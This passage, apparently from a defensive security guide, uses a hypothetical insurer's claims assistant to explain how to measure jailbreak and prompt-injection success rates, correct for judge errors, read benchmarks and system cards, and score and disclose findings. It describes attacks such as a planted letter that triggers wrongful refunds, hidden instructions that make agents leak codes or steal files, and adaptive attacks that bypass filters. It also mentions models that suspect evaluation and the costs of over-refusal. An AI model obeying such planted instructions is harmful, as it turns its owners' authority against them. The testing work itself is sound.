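- *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with each of two people on 81% to 82% of 288 replies, while the two people agreed with each other on only 76%. The study takes this as support for the judge, but it may also mean that the definition of success was vague.
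- *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on the same 279 conversations, and their F1 scores were 86%, 66% and 62%.

Raw agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. If people label most replies the same way, a judge that always gives that label will agree with them most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of replies from Qwen3-8B, but its kappa was only 0.12. On replies from Llama 3.1-8B, its kappa was 0.83.

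Schwinn and colleagues report the worst results, from the largest set of labels. They attacked four models in five ways and had people label 6,642 replies. On a sample of these with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four well-known judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test, was right on 45% of replies to plain requests from one model and 58% of those from another.

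The tests used very different replies. Gao's came from a collection that HarmBench's developers had made to validate their classifier. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT's, had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy refusals. Their results therefore show how badly judges handle doubtful replies, not the error rate over a whole test. Doubtful replies still matter, because a low success rate could be 2% or 9% depending on how they are judged.

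Using several judges may not solve this. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The insurer has to compare its judge's verdicts with human verdicts on its own assistant's replies, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the system prompt.

### Combine the verdicts

The same verdicts can produce several different numbers, all of which people call an attack success rate.

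| Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One attempt per goal, averaged over goals | The chance that a single try at a typical goal succeeds |
| Share of goals with at least one success in *K* attempts | What an attacker with *K* tries could reach |
| Share of goals reached by the best single attack | The danger from one attack that anybody could copy |
| Share of all attempts that succeed | How often these particular testers succeeded, with the goals they tried most counting most |

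Dziemian (2026) confirms in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the rates for each model in Gray Swan's indirect injection competition, such as 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, are shares of all attempts. A company that quoted only such a rate would mislead readers about what a persistent attacker could do.

If testers try 50 attack wordings on the same 200 goals and report the one that succeeds most often, part of its lead is luck. They should rerun that wording on new goals and report that result.

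Counting a goal as reached after one success in *K* attempts also gives the judge *K* chances to produce a false positive. If its FPR is 3% and its errors are independent, it would mark a perfectly safe assistant as failing on 26% of goals in ten tries and 78% in fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues' 83% for plain requests and the 88% for the best jailbreak both depend on automated judges and about fifty tries, so false positives may have inflated them.

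Schwinn and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they ran Best-of-N, the attack by Hughes and colleagues, for up to 10,000 tries per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. The insurer can also have a person confirm at least one flagged reply for every goal it counts as reached.

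### State the uncertainty

The insurer's 18 successes in 200 goals came from a random sample, so another sample would have given a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small proportions, gives a 95% range of about 6% to 14%. The testers would need nearly 800 goals to get within two percentage points of the true rate.

If none of the 200 attempts had succeeded, the true success rate, *a*, could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate is the value of *a* that would produce 200 failures in a row 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *a*)^200 = 0.05 gives about 1.5%. (A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher limit, 1.8%.) Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, which is useful for planning.

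This calculation assumes a perfect judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the faults in a customer-facing agent. It argues that a judged rate of zero can't set an upper limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some replies. If such labels showed that the insurer's judge caught only 20% of disclosures, the upper limit would rise from 1.5% to about 7.5%.

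Attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at each of 200 goals don't provide 2,000 independent results. Testers can account for this with a bootstrap. They draw 200 goals at random from their list, with repeats allowed, keep every attempt at each one, and recalculate the success rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same idea on reviews of 82 scientific papers, resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments.

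Similar goals cause the same problem. Suppose the testers had written ten goals for each of only 20 customers, and results for the same customer had a correlation of 0.5. The 200 goals would then provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval around 9% would widen to roughly 3% to 23%.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the insurer changes the system prompt and the number of successful goals falls from 18 to ten. If the testers had used 200 new goals, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from one point worse to nine points better, so the change could be luck. If they had repeated the same 200 goals, they could compare the results goal by goal. Perhaps ten goals that had succeeded now failed and two that had failed now succeeded. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, which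 is fairly good evidence of an improvement. Reusing the goals takes no extra work, but the comparison is fair only if the developers didn't write the repair around them.

### Correct for the judge's mistakes

If the testers know the judge's TPR and FPR, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test results and the judge's error rates.

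Suppose the insurer's staff label 150 other replies from the assistant. The judge catches 45 of 50 real disclosures and wrongly flags three of 100 harmless replies, so its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.03. The observed 9% becomes (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 6.9%. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 13%. This is wider than the original 6% to 14% because the staff estimated the judge's error rates from only 150 replies. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the FPR, since most replies are harmless. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the staff would label about five harmless replies for each disclosure.

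The correction fails if the judge is too inaccurate for the rate it has to measure. *ATTCK-R* estimates an FPR of about 0.12 and a miss rate of about 0.15 for its judge. If the insurer's judge had those error rates, the corrected figure would be (0.09 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12), or an impossible −4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the FPR. The testers could then conclude only that the true rate is probably low.

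*ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points. But with those error rates, the formula above gives an error that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were near zero, the judge would overstate it by about 12 points.

The correction is also unstable when TPR and FPR are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. A judge with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45 needs replacing, because the testers would divide by 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become ten points in the result.

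Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. This corrects for false positives but not for missed successes. Precision also falls as successes become rarer, as it does for scanners, so precision measured on a test with many successes will be too high for a test with few. Lee and colleagues' correction doesn't have this weakness, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled replies and the test. It also applies to single replies, so testers can't put the share of goals reached in ten tries directly into the formula.

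Human labels alone may give a more precise rate than an LLM judge corrected with those labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies. For every judge, the same number of human labels would have been more precise on their own. On an easier task, one judge did better than the labels alone. At the insurer, a claims handler can read all 200 replies in a day, so the testers don't need a corrected rate for a test of that size.

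Ten attempts per goal produce 2,000 replies, too many for staff to review without help. Suppose the judge flags 150. Staff read all 150 to remove the false positives, then read a random 300 of the 1,850 replies that the judge passed. If they find no disclosures among the 300, up to about 1% of the passed replies, or roughly 18, could still be disclosures. The testers can report the confirmed successes as a minimum and state how many the judge might have missed.

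### When one success is enough

Some findings don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their argument to red teaming used as an "existence proof", where the testers only want to show that something can happen. One logged run is enough to show that a model file is malicious. The panel that shows customers their neighbours' letters fails every time, so one look is enough, and making 200 attempts would only delay the repair.

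The testers also shouldn't calculate a rate from exploratory work. The tester who spent a day rewording her requests dropped the ones that showed no promise and kept working on the ones that almost succeeded, so the share that succeeded depends mostly on when she stopped. She should report what worked and how long it took to find. If the insurer wants to know how often an attack she found succeeds, she can keep its wording the same and run it on new goals.

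The insurer also doesn't need a rate if it would make the same decision whatever the rate was. The director of claims accepted up to one wrongful refund in 100 attempts, but she might accept no disclosures of medical records. One confirmed disclosure would then keep the assistant offline, and the testers could spend the remaining attempts finding out how it happened.

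## Choosing a public benchmark and reading its scores

The hypothetical insurer's success rates are for one application with one LLM. If the insurer wants to replace that LLM, it needs results for other models, and it can't build a test application around every model on the market. Public benchmarks are a shortcut because other people have already run them on many models. But a score depends on the test as well as the model, so before relying on one, the insurer has to find out what the testers did.

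### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark for attacks on LLM applications has five parts: attack goals, attacks, the target's settings, a judge and a rule for turning verdicts into a score. The settings include the system prompt, the tools and any filters. Changing one part can change the score even if the model stays the same.

AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. It simulates office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains how a test case works. The agent receives an ordinary task from a user, then comes across data containing an attack. The attack might tell the agent to send a login code to a stranger, and it succeeds if the agent does so. AgentDojo also measures whether agents complete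 their users' tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. An agent that refused to do anything would have a perfect security score but would be useless. An unsigned wiki page, also titled *AgentDojo*, gives the benchmark's size as 97 tasks and 629 security cases.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, scores jailbreaks in its AILuminate series by comparing a model's results with and without them. For text models, testers first send 1,200 public prompts without any jailbreak. They then apply jailbreak techniques and grade the new replies by the same rules. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the "Resilience Gap". A model that answers many harmful requests without a jailbreak could have a small gap, so readers need both results. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse with jailbreaks than without them.

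### Benchmarks in use in 2026

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were the usual benchmarks for jailbreaks. Each combines a fixed list of harmful requests with an automated judge. No single benchmark has replaced them, and HarmBench is still in use. Srivastava and colleagues list it among five datasets that red-teaming studies refer to. Newer benchmarks measure more than the share of requests that a model answers, and several test agents.

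*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that Anthropic worked with Gray Swan and the British and US government institutes to develop a benchmark of indirect prompt injection (IPI) for agents.

| Benchmark | Attack goals | Attacks | Score | Main drawback for the insurer |
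|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5 | Harmful answers to text, or to text with an image | Jailbreak techniques applied to standard requests | Fall in the safety grade under attack | A draft, and the results don't name the models |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Attempts to find a reliable jailbreak | Cost to the attacker | Only four models, and goals unrelated to insurance |
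| AgentDojo | Harmful actions by an agent with tools | A public set that testers can extend | Successful attacks, and users' tasks completed | Developers have had years to study the attacks |
| IPI benchmark | Harmful actions while coding, using tools or operating a screen | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | Chance of success within one and 15 attempts | The developer of some of the tested models helped to build it |

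AILuminate can't help the insurer choose a model, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the systems it grades. Three were graded "Very Good" and none "Excellent". Cisco (2026) also objects that HarmBench and AILuminate are single-turn tests, which understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Cisco sells AI security products, but its objection is reasonable, since many jailbreaks need several messages.

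AgentDojo suits the insurer best because the insurer can run it on any LLM, and it tests hidden instructions in an agent's data, which are much like the claimant's planted letter. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also describes a standard for agents, but it is still in development.

### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Once attacks are public, developers can train a model to resist them or write filters that recognise them. The model's score then improves, although a slightly different attack might still work.

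CAISI measured the difference in January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It tested agents that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks well. Its staff and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. They therefore couldn't have tailored the attacks' wording to the test tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target application.

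CAISI then looked separately at five attack goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but running a malicious program often succeeded and the theft rarely did. The insurer would want those separate figures, because an unwanted email and a malicious program do very different amounts of damage.

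The average rose only to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, which suggests that some attacks were unlikely to work however often the testers repeated them. A persistent attacker would probably do better by changing the attack than by repeating it.

These percentages are for an old model, but the case for testing with new attacks still holds. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a follow-up about a year later, argues that tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep changing their methods. CAISI plans to improve its own tests using contestants' strategies from Gray Swan's second competition.

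*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) applied the idea to defences. Its researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, some used an LLM trained to write better attacks, and others used a program that altered attacks and kept the best. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

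| Defence | Number tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter for suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; for the other, attackers made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy |

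AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt defences, and 2% of the time against one of the trained models. One of those prompt defences, Spotlighting, resembles the labels that the insurer puts around customers' letters. PromptGuard, one of the filters, also looks much better on fixed attacks. In Meta's own test, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, according to the wiki page on AgentDojo. Adapted attacks got past it more than 90% of the time.

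Unlike the insurer's claimant, the attackers had ample computing power, and their program received each filter's confidence score after every try. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often one will. It also found filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is fair evidence that copied attacks will fail, but it doesn't reliably predict whether someone who studies the application for a month will succeed.

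Passing automated attacks can also give false reassurance. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because it counts a case as broken if any contestant succeeded. But an attacker needs only one success, so the insurer should include people in its tests.

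### Reading a prompt-injection table

A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on the IPI benchmark from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Developer | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
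| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

**Attempts.** Opus 5's single-attempt rate is 0.2%. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-attempt rate of 20.0% would make a tenfold difference look like a hundredfold one. The insurer's claimant can send 30 letters, so even the 15-attempt rate understates the risk he poses.

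The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so the 2.0% doesn't show what would happen if someone adapted an attack to Opus 5. An Anthropic system card has separate headings for adaptive attackers and for a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding faults. The insurer would learn more from those results about a claimant with the patience to refine an attack. Anthropic also helped build the benchmark, and its models score best on it. Two government institutes were also involved, which is some reassurance, but Anthropic may still know the test better than its rivals.

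**Safeguards and tasks.** A model can score very differently on its own than as part of a finished product. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported both figures. For an agent that operated a screen, VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For a coding agent, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The insurer should look for the row closest to its own application, then ask whether the model it rents would come with the same safeguards.

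Anthropic reports even better results for Opus 5 in its own software. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's browser tests also don't cover letters, which the insurer's assistant reads.

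**Other companies' tables.** The OpenAI and Meta rows come from the same benchmark as the Claude rows, so the comparison is reasonable if Anthropic ran every model with similar settings. A figure from OpenAI's own card would be harder to compare. Even one testing company's results for the same model can differ widely when the attacks and scoring differ. Dziemian and colleagues found that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on another Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

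Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards that its products use.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's test cases get into a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers to a mathematics test, or refuse the published requests in an attack test but answer new ones that are just as harmful. Training a model on public attacks to make it safer can have the same effect. The attack score falls, but it becomes a worse guide to attacks outside the benchmark.

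The insurer can check for this by writing new versions of some public cases, with equally difficult goals and the same style of attack. If the new versions succeed much more often, part of the model's score probably comes from familiarity with the public cases. CAISI's increase from 11% to 81% doesn't measure contamination alone, because its red teamers also designed better attacks.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on two models that Anthropic released in November. Both were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Test letters that look like the insurer's real post should reduce this problem, while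 invented customers called "Test User 7" would make it worse.

A benchmark is saturated when most good models get nearly perfect scores, so it can no longer rank them. TechFeed reports that the IPI benchmark replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. Opus 5 has little room to improve on the new benchmark too, since only 0.2% of attack attempts against it succeed. But a saturated benchmark can still reveal a new fault. If an LLM resisted every attack last month and its updated version fails 20 of them, the insurer should find out why before installing the update.

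### Over-refusal as the cost of a low score

The easiest way to lower an attack success rate is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. If the insurer's filter stops any letter that tells the reader to ignore something, it will catch some planted instructions, but it will also stop a letter from a customer who writes "please ignore my last letter, I have found the receipt". If the insurer receives 40,000 genuine letters a year and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, 400 customers will have to wait for a clerk.

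*The Attacker Moves Second* found that many successful injections looked like ordinary business text. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless messages much more often.

A model can have a low refusal rate while the filters around it block many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests", but in the same system card it says its cybersecurity filters temporarily have a wider safety margin while it works to reduce their false alarms. A buyer who read only the model's refusal rate would miss those blocks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also accepts that its filters will block some harmless uses.

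According to Help Net Security, Anthropic later recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the new safeguards as equally robust. If they are, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. But the number of blocks alone can't confirm this, because it also falls when a filter misses more harmful requests. The insurer needs the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary requests that are blocked, both measured on the same version with the same settings.

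### A procedure for the insurer

A public score measures a model, but the insurer's risk depends on the whole application. The payment check blocks wrongful refunds even when the LLM generates a request for one. A more attack-resistant LLM wouldn't fix the panel that displays neighbours' letters.

The insurer therefore runs three kinds of test.

1. **A public set, for comparison over time.** The testers run AgentDojo on every LLM they consider and after every update. They use one fixed copy, such as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the version that the US institute extended, and keep the system prompt, number of attempts and judge the same. If they have to change the benchmark, they run the current LLM on both versions, so that they can tell a change in the test from a change in the model.

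2. **A private set, for the insurer's own harms.** This contains the 200 privacy goals, the 149 planted letters and 300 ordinary letters, some of which resemble attacks. The developers may see half of each group. The testers keep the rest to check that a repair works on cases the developers haven't seen. If the insurer rents an LLM, the contract should forbid the supplier to train on these cases.

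3. **Fresh attackers, before each release.** Two people who didn't build the defences spend three days trying to beat them. They receive a full description of the filters and checks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends for human red teams. They develop attacks on some invented customers and measure them on others, as CAISI did with its office tasks. Any attack that works joins the private set.

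Suppose a candidate LLM reduces the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14% to 2%. On the private set, one of the 149 planted letters gets it to ask for a refund, but it refuses to process 15 of the 300 ordinary letters, compared with two for the current LLM. The fresh attackers then find a wording that produces a refund request in nine of 60 new cases. The payment check rejects all nine requests.

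Based on the public score alone, the insurer might have switched at once. The other tests showed that the new LLM still needs the payment check, and that at a 5% refusal rate about 2,000 genuine letters a year would go to a clerk. The insurer can ask the developers to reduce refusals. It can then repeat all three tests, because a change that makes the LLM accept more ordinary letters may also make it accept more planted ones.

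## Rating a finding and disclosing it

The hypothetical insurer's testers now have a list of faults, and its engineers can't repair them all this week. Severity ratings help the engineers decide which to repair first. If a fault is in another organisation's software, the testers also have to decide whom to tell and when to make the fault public.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

A publicly known software flaw usually has three labels. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw its own identifier, so people know they are discussing the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies the underlying mistake. CWE-502, for example, is deserialization of untrusted data. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or higher is critical.

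CVE-2025-32434 is the flaw that let a TorchScript file run commands through PyTorch's restricted loader. Its official CVE record classifies it as CWE-502 and answers the CVSS 4.0 questions as follows:

| Question | Answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | The victim can download the file from the internet |
| Is the attack complex, or does it need special conditions? | No | The same file works every time |
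| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | Anyone can publish a file |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | Some servers load files automatically |
| How badly does it affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three | The file can run any command |
| Does it directly harm other systems? | No | The commands run on the machine that loaded the file |

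These answers give a score of 9.3, which is critical. In the same record, the US agency CISA said it knew of no exploitation but that attackers could automate the attack.

Whether an attack requires another person to act is debatable, because somebody often chooses to load the file. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) assumes that a user must actively take part, and rates the risk high instead of critical. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the later memory flaw in the same loader, which is partly why that flaw scores 8.8. The answer depends on whether a person or an automated process loads the files.

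Raters disagree more about the PickleScan flaw in which a wrong file extension defeated the scan. JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025) describes a remote attacker and scores the flaw 9.3. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) describes a local attack that requires a user's involvement and scores it 7.8. GitLab also classifies the flaw as a failed protection mechanism instead of CWE-502, which makes sense because PickleScan never loads the file.

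A CVSS score is hard to interpret without the CVSS version and the answers used to calculate it. Under version 3.1, the answers for CVE-2025-32434 would give a score of 9.8.

### Flaw or documented behaviour?

Maintainers generally don't accept code execution from a pickle file as a flaw in their library. The *Security Policy* supplied with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that "Pytorch models are programs" and compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code. It tells users never to load an untrusted file with the restriction off, and it doesn't count the risks of untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. NVIDIA takes a similar position on Model Optimizer, its library for making models more efficient. Its policy states that safe use depends on where users get their models, how they check them and how well they protect the machine.

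This position is partly reasonable. Pickle has to call functions to rebuild many harmless models, so a library can't ban those calls outright. But a warning protects only people who read it, and PyTorch effectively conceded this when it made the restricted loader the default.

CVE-2025-32434 was different because PyTorch had described the restricted loader as safe. The person who reported it wrote in the advisory, which OSV reproduces, that users turned the restriction on because they knew loading without it was dangerous.

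A harder case arose in March 2026, when ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported that PyTorch's loader for .pt2 files could fall back to unrestricted pickle without warning and had no setting to prevent this. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), which appears to describe the same fault, scores it 7.8 and notes that PyTorch had not yet responded. PyTorch could argue that its policy already warns about untrusted models, but ez-lbz has the better argument, because users can't follow the advice to keep the restriction on if the loader doesn't offer one.

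In most cases, what matters is whether somebody led users to expect a safe load:

| What happened | Is it a software flaw? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's file contains a harmful command | No, it is malware | The hub removes the file, and anyone who loaded it checks their machine |
| An honest author publishes a model only as a pickle | No, the risk is documented | The author adds a SafeTensors version |
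| A restricted loader runs a forbidden command | Yes | The library's maintainers |
| A scanner passes a file that it should recognise as dangerous | Yes | The scanner's maintainers |
| A company's server loads strangers' files with `pickle.load` | Yes, in the company's application | The company |

The insurer's staging server loaded an unapproved marked file from its model folder. This flaw is the insurer's to fix, and reporting it to Python's maintainers would achieve nothing.

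### Why CVSS fits prompt injection poorly

CVSS suits some attacks on LLM applications. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order. CVSS can rate the resulting loss of confidential data. The insurer's panel that shows neighbours' letters also exposes confidential data, and does so every time.

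Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS doesn't suit harmful, misleading or biased output. CVSS 4.0 has a safety metric, but it concerns predictable injuries from exploiting a technical flaw. It would be little help in rating a reply that wrongly tells a family their insurance policy doesn't cover a fire.

The planted letter is difficult to score because it works only some of the time, and CVSS rates an attack's complexity but not how often it succeeds. The testers needed a day to find the wording, which then produced six refunds in 149 attempts. Suppose they record that the attacker works remotely, has an ordinary customer's account, needs nobody else's help and does limited damage to the integrity of the payment records. The score is then 5.3 (medium) if they rate the complexity low, and 2.3 (low) if they rate it high. In both cases, a claimant who sends 30 independent letters,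 each with a 4% success rate, has a 71% chance of at least one refund.

The harm also depends on the application. The same paragraph might make a bare LLM write a strange sentence, make the claims assistant pay £480, and make another company's agent delete a database, so the LLM's developer can't give the fault a single score that is right for every customer.

A repair may not last, either. PickleScan's users can check that they have version 0.0.31 or later, but no version number can confirm that a jailbreak has stopped working for good. After learning of Crescendo, a jailbreak spread over several messages, Microsoft updated the software behind its Copilot assistants to reduce the attack's effect. It also said that it would keep updating its protections as people found new ways around them. The insurer should therefore set a retest date for each prompt-injection finding, even after a repair.

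### The planted letter on two other scales

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds the risks of an agent to a CVSS score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. The rater gives ten features of the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 each and adds them up. The score is then:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × features/10 × threat) × mitigation

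The threat value is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

Using OWASP's definitions, the insurer's testers rate the assistant as it was when they found the fault:

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 1 | It pays refunds of up to £500 |
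| Power of its tools | 0.5 | It can move money, but only in small refunds |
| Controlled by ordinary language | 1 | Text in a letter can trigger a payment |
| Uses information about its surroundings | 0.5 | It sees claims and letters, but little else |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 1 | The same letter may or may not work |
| Hard to trace | 0.5 | The logs show the text and the tool call, but not why the LLM made it |
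| Keeps information between sessions | 1 | A planted letter stays in the letter store |
| Changes identity, works with other agents, modifies itself | 0 | It does none of these |

The features add up to 5.5. With a CVSS score of 5.3, a demonstrated attack and no effective mitigation, the result is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 7.8, which is rated high. Starting from the CVSS score of 2.3 would give 6.4, which is rated medium.

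Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a guide that rates severity by category instead of by formula. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, without any user interaction. If the attack needs some user interaction, the rating is "important". An attack that only influences the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately.

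The planted letter doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories. The claimant obtains the refund on his own claim, so on a literal reading he hasn't acted on behalf of another user. But he has used the insurer's authority to make a payment he couldn't make himself. If the insurer counts as the other user, the finding is critical, because none of its staff has to click anything. If it doesn't, the guide lists no suitable severity, although Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted cases as it sees fit.

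| Scale | Rating | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 5.3, medium | 2.3, low, if the attack counts as complex |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.8, high | 6.4, medium, for the same reason |
| Microsoft's guide | Critical | No set severity, if the insurer isn't "another user" |

The two AI scales disagree because Microsoft's categories depend on whose data or authority the attacker gains and whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work, while AIVSS depends heavily on what the agent can do. Neither scale accounts for the 4% success rate or the £500 limit.

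AIVSS also inflates low scores. OWASP describes an agent's abilities as amplifying a technical flaw, but the formula adds points instead of multiplying the original score. A flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still get 5.3 in this assistant. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. A company with many agents might find almost every flaw rated high or critical, which wouldn't help it decide what to repair first.

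Repairs also have a limited effect on the score. The payment check now rejects every wrongful refund in the test. Even if the testers call it a strong mitigation, the score falls only to 5.2 unless they also change the CVSS answers. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents behave unpredictably, but it calls the 0.67 figure provisional and has not yet checked it against real deployments. It advises raters to compare severity bands instead of decimals and never to average scores.

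The insurer could reasonably record the original finding as high and note beside it that six of 149 attempts succeeded, each gaining £480. A claimant who sent 30 letters could expect to gain about £580 for £300 of time and postage. The director of claims will probably find these figures more useful than any of the three scores.

### The steps of a disclosure

The payment check protects only the insurer. If the testers try the planted paragraph on the bare LLM with several other invented tools and it often works there too, other companies that use the same open-weight LLM may be at risk. In that case, the insurer should tell the LLM's developer.

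1. **Reproduce the fault.** The testers repeat the attack on a clean copy and record the versions, settings, attempts and successes.
2. **Limit the harm.** They use invented data and harmless markers, delete anything private that they obtained by accident, and share the exact wording only with people who need it.
3. **Find the owner.** They look for a private reporting channel. PyTorch, for instance, takes reports through a security form on GitHub. According to OSV, PyTorch learned of the .pt2 fault through a pull request, a proposed code change that on an open project anyone can usually read, including attackers.
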